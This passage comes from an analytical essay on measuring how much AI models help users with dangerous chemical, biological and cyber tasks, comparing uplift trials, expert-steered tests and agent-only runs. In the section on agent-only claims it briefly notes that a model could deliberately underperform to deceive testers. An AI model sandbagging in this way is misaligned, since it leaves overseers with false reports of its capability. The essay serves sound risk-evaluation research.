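For a given task, scoring rule and budget, let *A* be the success rate of the relevant users with the model, *B* their baseline without it, and *S* the success rate of an expert team steering the model. The users' uplift *U* is *A* − *B*. If the team does at least as well as the users, *A* can't exceed *S*, so:

$$U = A - B \le S - B$$

Suppose experts steering a model complete a hard task 4% of the time, while novices with only the internet complete it 1% of the time. If novices with the model do no better than the experts, access to it can raise their success rate by at most three percentage points, but that would still quadruple the rate. A low expert success rate therefore limits the number of extra successes per hundred people much more tightly than it limits the ratio of the novices' two success rates.

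Low uplift doesn't imply low success under expert steering. In the invented table used throughout, the model raises novices' success rate from 6% to 9%, while domain experts reach 65% with the same model. Uplift can be small even when the model is capable, because users may get little out of it or may already do well without it.

The limit can also be very loose. With the experts' 65% as *S*, the limit on the novices' gain is 59 points, but they gain 3. A tester can get a tighter limit from a weaker team, as long as that team does at least as well as the users. The specialists in using models succeed 25% of the time, which limits the novices' gain to 19 points. The same 25% can't limit the domain experts' gain, because the specialists do worse than the experts. It would give a limit of minus 25 points, but the model adds 15.

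A small panel can only estimate the true success rate. None of the twelve biologists in Anthropic's protocol trial succeeded with Mythos Preview, but the true rate could be as high as 22%. So even if novices would do no better than those biologists, the model could still give them an uplift of up to 22 percentage points.

### Testing the premises

Expert teams can do worse than other users. In the on-screen biology study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so an expert who overrules good advice could do worse than a novice who follows it. In Anthropic's protocol trial, the model alone had slightly fewer critical failures than biologists using it. The steering team should therefore include runs of the model working alone, and use the best approach it finds to set the limit. Even then, the team may outperform only the average user, because a thousand users could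 include someone better than anyone on the team.

The budgets being compared also have to match. A model's failure after two hours of expert steering gives little reassurance about an attacker with two months. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review published in September 2026, raises a related concern about Anthropic's RNA design test. Human participants had two to three hours, and the review puts the pay of such researchers at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The model could use a million tokens (small chunks of text), which cost $50. The review estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it could do with an equal budget.

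The test task must also be a valid proxy for the harmful task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks by features such as complexity, required expertise and materials, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. This is better than relying on a designer's intuition, but their standards are low for ruling out a catastrophe. In one place they would accept a proxy that explains just over 25% of the variation in results on other tasks. In another they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation. Full validation also requires measuring uplift on the harmful task itself, but researchers use proxies because they can't do that safely.

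Finally, the baseline, *B*, must be that of the users the claim is about. If people in the control group secretly use AI, *B* will be too high and the calculated limit on uplift will be too low. A tester who doesn't know the baseline can assume it is zero, so that uplift can't exceed the steered result, *S*. This limit is useful only when *S* is very low.

### When the experts succeed

As the guided hacking agent showed, a strong result with expert steering doesn't establish how much the model helped unless similar experts have tried the task without it. Transcripts can help, since they show who suggested the decisive steps. But an expert may let the model suggest something they would have thought of a minute later, so a control group is much more convincing.

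The experts' success with the model refutes the claim that nobody can succeed with it, even if they did most of the work themselves. If they would have succeeded without the model, the developer can give up that claim without conceding that the model adds any danger.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state the people, tasks and settings their results apply to. Developers could do the same for each inability claim. In the table, "sufficient" means enough to support the claim for the tested task, if the study is sound and large enough.

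| Claim | Sufficient evidence | Supporting evidence | Irrelevant on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices gain little from the model today | A trial with novices that excludes a small margin, or failure by a stronger team steering the model | Records showing that the model misleads novices | Experts' success with the model |
| No realistic user can succeed with the model | Repeated failure by a team at least as capable as any such user | Failures by novices, or by the model alone | A trial that finds no difference between groups |
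| The model cannot replace a rare specialist | Teams with the model but no specialist do much worse than teams with a specialist | Errors that take a specialist to catch | A small gain for specialists themselves |
| The model cannot act alone | Repeated failure in agent-only runs with strong tools and training, plus evidence against sandbagging | Experts who repeatedly have to rescue the model | Low uplift among people |
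| Released weights will stay safe as methods improve | None available at the time of release | Failure by a wide margin, even after hostile training and expert steering | Refusals, filters and plans to retest |

The claim about novices applies only to what they can do today, a limit that is easy to overlook. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the report on the 16 interviews, quotes a researcher who complains that people often confuse how well users do now with how well they would do after a few more years of learning. A steered test partly covers later performance because it can include people who already have that practice.

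A null result from an uplift trial doesn't support the claim that no user can succeed. The Active Site trial detected no uplift, but a few novices in each group, including the group with models, completed all three core tasks.

A study by Gupta and colleagues also shows that a model can be capable without providing uplift. Experts found expert-level instruction in 69% of the chemical plans written with the model, but the researchers confirmed no material uplift in that domain. They would conclude that a model provides uplift only if it meets all their capability criteria, including expert-level instruction, material improvement over a search engine, and a high enough chance that the plans would succeed. This rule avoids false alarms, but a developer shouldn't use a "no uplift" result to claim that its model can't give expert instruction. The researchers also report each criterion separately.

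Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused concern and updated its content filters. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This result supports releasing the model with those protections, but an inability claim has to hold without them.

To show that a model can't replace a specialist, the developer needs a task that specialists do better than non-specialists. The most important comparison is then between non-specialists with the model and specialists without it. Neither group's uplift alone can show whether the model replaces a specialist, so Anthropic could judge in June, without contradiction, that Mythos 5 would help well-resourced teams but could not replace scarce experts.

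The September review agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below the CB-2 threshold. But it objects that the conclusion depends on the subjective judgements of very few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that Anthropic reports no independent assessment of its chemical and biological evidence. The objections seem fair. A few experts can show convincingly that a model makes a certain mistake, but showing that the mistake would stop a well-resourced team takes more people and preferably a comparison group.

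For the claim that a model can't act alone, a steered failure can be stronger evidence than an agent-only failure. If the steering team tried both guiding the model and letting it work without help, and neither succeeded, the model probably couldn't have succeeded alone with the same tools and budget. But a steered success doesn't show that the model could succeed alone. A model that deliberately underperforms could deceive testers in either setup, which is why the table includes evidence against sandbagging.

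No test at release can show what people will later do with published weights. A developer could defend a narrower claim, such as that no likely improvement within a year would make the model dangerous. The evidence for that claim would be strongest if the model still failed easier versions of the harmful task after skilled attackers had retrained and steered it.

### Three views about which evidence matters most

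Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift should be a core measure of AI safety. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know what the release would change. Experts looking for dangerous behaviour often stop once the model produces harmful content, without finding out whether anyone could use it. Benchmark scores don't show this either, because they tend to follow general ability, but an uplift trial measures it directly.

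The available trials fall well short of the standards Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Of the nine public evaluations they list of people using AI for harmful tasks, four gave no sample size and only one published its data. They recommend equivalence tests against margins set in advance, lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, and 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter.

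However, their example of the smallest effect that would matter is a fivefold increase in success. At Active Site's 6.6% baseline, a trial with 95% power would need only about 53 people per group to detect that increase, but about 525 to detect a doubling. Active Site's trial was large enough to detect a fivefold increase, and its interval for the risk ratio excluded one. But the forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute associated a fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, and few people would regard that as the smallest increase in risk worth detecting.

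Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, makes a more limited case for trials in an essay for METR. Companies could once rule out some risks by showing that models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks no longer work for this, so Righetti thinks developers now need trials. Researchers had also disagreed about novices' baseline ability, which the Active Site trial measured. They can now better judge how much a future gain of, say, 15 points would matter.

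Righetti calls trials perhaps "first among equals", but says they can't be the only basis for assessing risk, partly because nobody yet knows whether they generally overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them. This view seems right for claims about novices, but a trial with novices would not be the leading evidence for a claim about replacing specialists.

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that researchers should worry more about experts. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they could probably exploit a better model before novices can. By the time a novice trial finds a large effect, people with partial expertise may have been using the same abilities for months or years. Past attackers often had training. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons, and a senior biodefence researcher probably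 sent the anthrax letters of 2001. An expert might also do far more damage with each attempt.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one in a million Americans wanted to cause mass deaths, that would be about 300 people, but the expected number among 200,000 people with biology doctorates would be 0.2. In the invented table, the model raises the success rate by 3 percentage points for novices and 15 for experts. If all these people tried, the model's help would lead to 9 extra successes among the novices and 0.03 among the experts. Each expert attack would then have to do 300 times as much damage as a novice attack for the added harm to be equal. That is conceivable if an attack could start a pandemic. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack, which the historical cases give some reason to doubt. If the model didn't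 help novices at all, all the extra risk would come from experts, however few there were.

Whether experts gain first probably depends on the task. Experts can already carry out many established procedures, so a model may help them little but help novices a lot. On a problem that nobody can solve yet, a model would probably help experts first. The evidence so far is mixed. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's first trial, though the experts used a less restricted model. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview had the opposite impression.

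Otherwise, the three views conflict less than they seem to. Vaccaro and colleagues also consider benchmarks and red teaming essential, and they want trials to vary users' training, the available tools and the computing budget. Those additions would make an uplift trial more like expert-steered elicitation. Critics who emphasise experts are mostly talking about a different threat, so a null result for novices doesn't contradict them.

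Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on evidence from several studies with different designs. This works only if the studies address the same claim. A null result for novices and a low rating from an expert panel could support two separate claims, in which case there is only one piece of evidence for each.

### Designs that combine the methods

The most useful addition to a trial would be a second level of expertise. Researchers would recruit novices and experts, then randomly assign people within each group to work with or without the model. They could then compare uplift between the groups and see how much of the experts' success came from the model.

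A group of trained users would help explain a low result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that coached novices succeed 18% of the time with the model and 7% without it. Their uplift is 11 points, compared with 3 for untrained novices, so poor use of the model lowered the untrained novices' uplift by at least 8 points. Both coached groups would need equally long training, and the control group would learn to search the internet well. Otherwise, the extra teaching might explain the difference.

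If a trial also has an agent-only group, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the success rate of people with the model by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. In the invented table, this ratio is 1.3 for domain experts, who do better with the model than either does alone. It is 0.45 for novices, who succeed with the model less than half as often as the model does alone (20%). A developer who saw only the novices' 3-point uplift would miss this sign that better software could soon help novices much more.

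Experts vary so much that a trial comparing separate groups needs many of them. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, and compare their two results. The tasks must be equally difficult, and what experts learn from the model may still help them when they later work without it. If half the experts use the model first, comparing them with the other half shows roughly how large this effect is.

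Gupta and colleagues used a different two-stage design. One group wrote plans with a search engine on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. Other groups worked for only one day, with or without the model. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could partly reflect the extra time. A group that used only the search engine on both days would have shown how much the extra time helped.

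Running every combination for every model would be wasteful, so developers could begin with expert-steered and agent-only tests. If strong teams fail by a wide margin on a task that any attacker would have to complete, the inequality makes a separate novice trial largely unnecessary for that task. If the teams succeed, the developer needs comparison groups to find out how much the model adds and for whom. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

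Trials could also show which quicker tests are worth trusting. Righetti proposes running detailed trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers use on each new model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a statistical model to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running a new human trial whenever the prediction passes a set threshold.

Two trials a year, each testing one model, would give only four results after two years, hardly enough to estimate the effect of even two or three benchmarks. Researchers would also have to extrapolate from weak models to stronger ones, perhaps using benchmarks on which all the new models score about the same. Testing several models in each trial would help. Righetti says that adding a model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants, but measuring each model's effect separately would take more participants.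 For now, predictions based on benchmarks seem good enough to help decide when to run another trial, but too uncertain to replace one.

### Cost, timing and releases that can't be undone

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which by Righetti's figures is more than the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) but less than LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Researchers can rerun a benchmark on new models, but that helps less when models surpass the experts within months. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 640 novices instead of 153. Such a trial would cost about $8 million if costs rose in proportion, but probably less because most of Active Site's costs were fixed. A leading AI developer could afford this, especially if several companies shared the bill.

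People and time are scarcer. Active Site needed four people working full-time for over a year. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants or teams, and experts assessed each plan four to six times. Trials with expert teams will be even harder, because suitable people are rare, success on a new problem is hard to define, and dangerous research needs closer supervision.

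Developers usually plan to release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. The cyberattack trial by Aguirre and colleagues, with 157 participants, ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and newer models and tools had overtaken its results by April. Righetti suggests that, if decisions required constant evidence, researchers could keep a trial running and recruit new participants as each model appeared. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because developing good ones takes months.

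A developer can release a closed model before a trial finishes and tighten its safeguards if the result is worrying. Righetti accepts this only if the likely harm in the meantime is tolerable and the next trial isn't too far away. This compromise is reasonable for many models, although the developer can't take back advice that users have already received.

A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are published. Suppose a developer wrongly judges a model safe, and the model causes the same expected harm each month it is in use. If the model is closed and a trial reveals the mistake after six months, the developer can withdraw it and the harm stops. If the weights are open and the model stays in use for five years, it causes ten times as much expected harm. To keep the overall risk the same as for the closed model, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a mistake to a tenth,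 for example from 10% to 1%. Even that would be too lenient if attackers got better at using the model during those five years.
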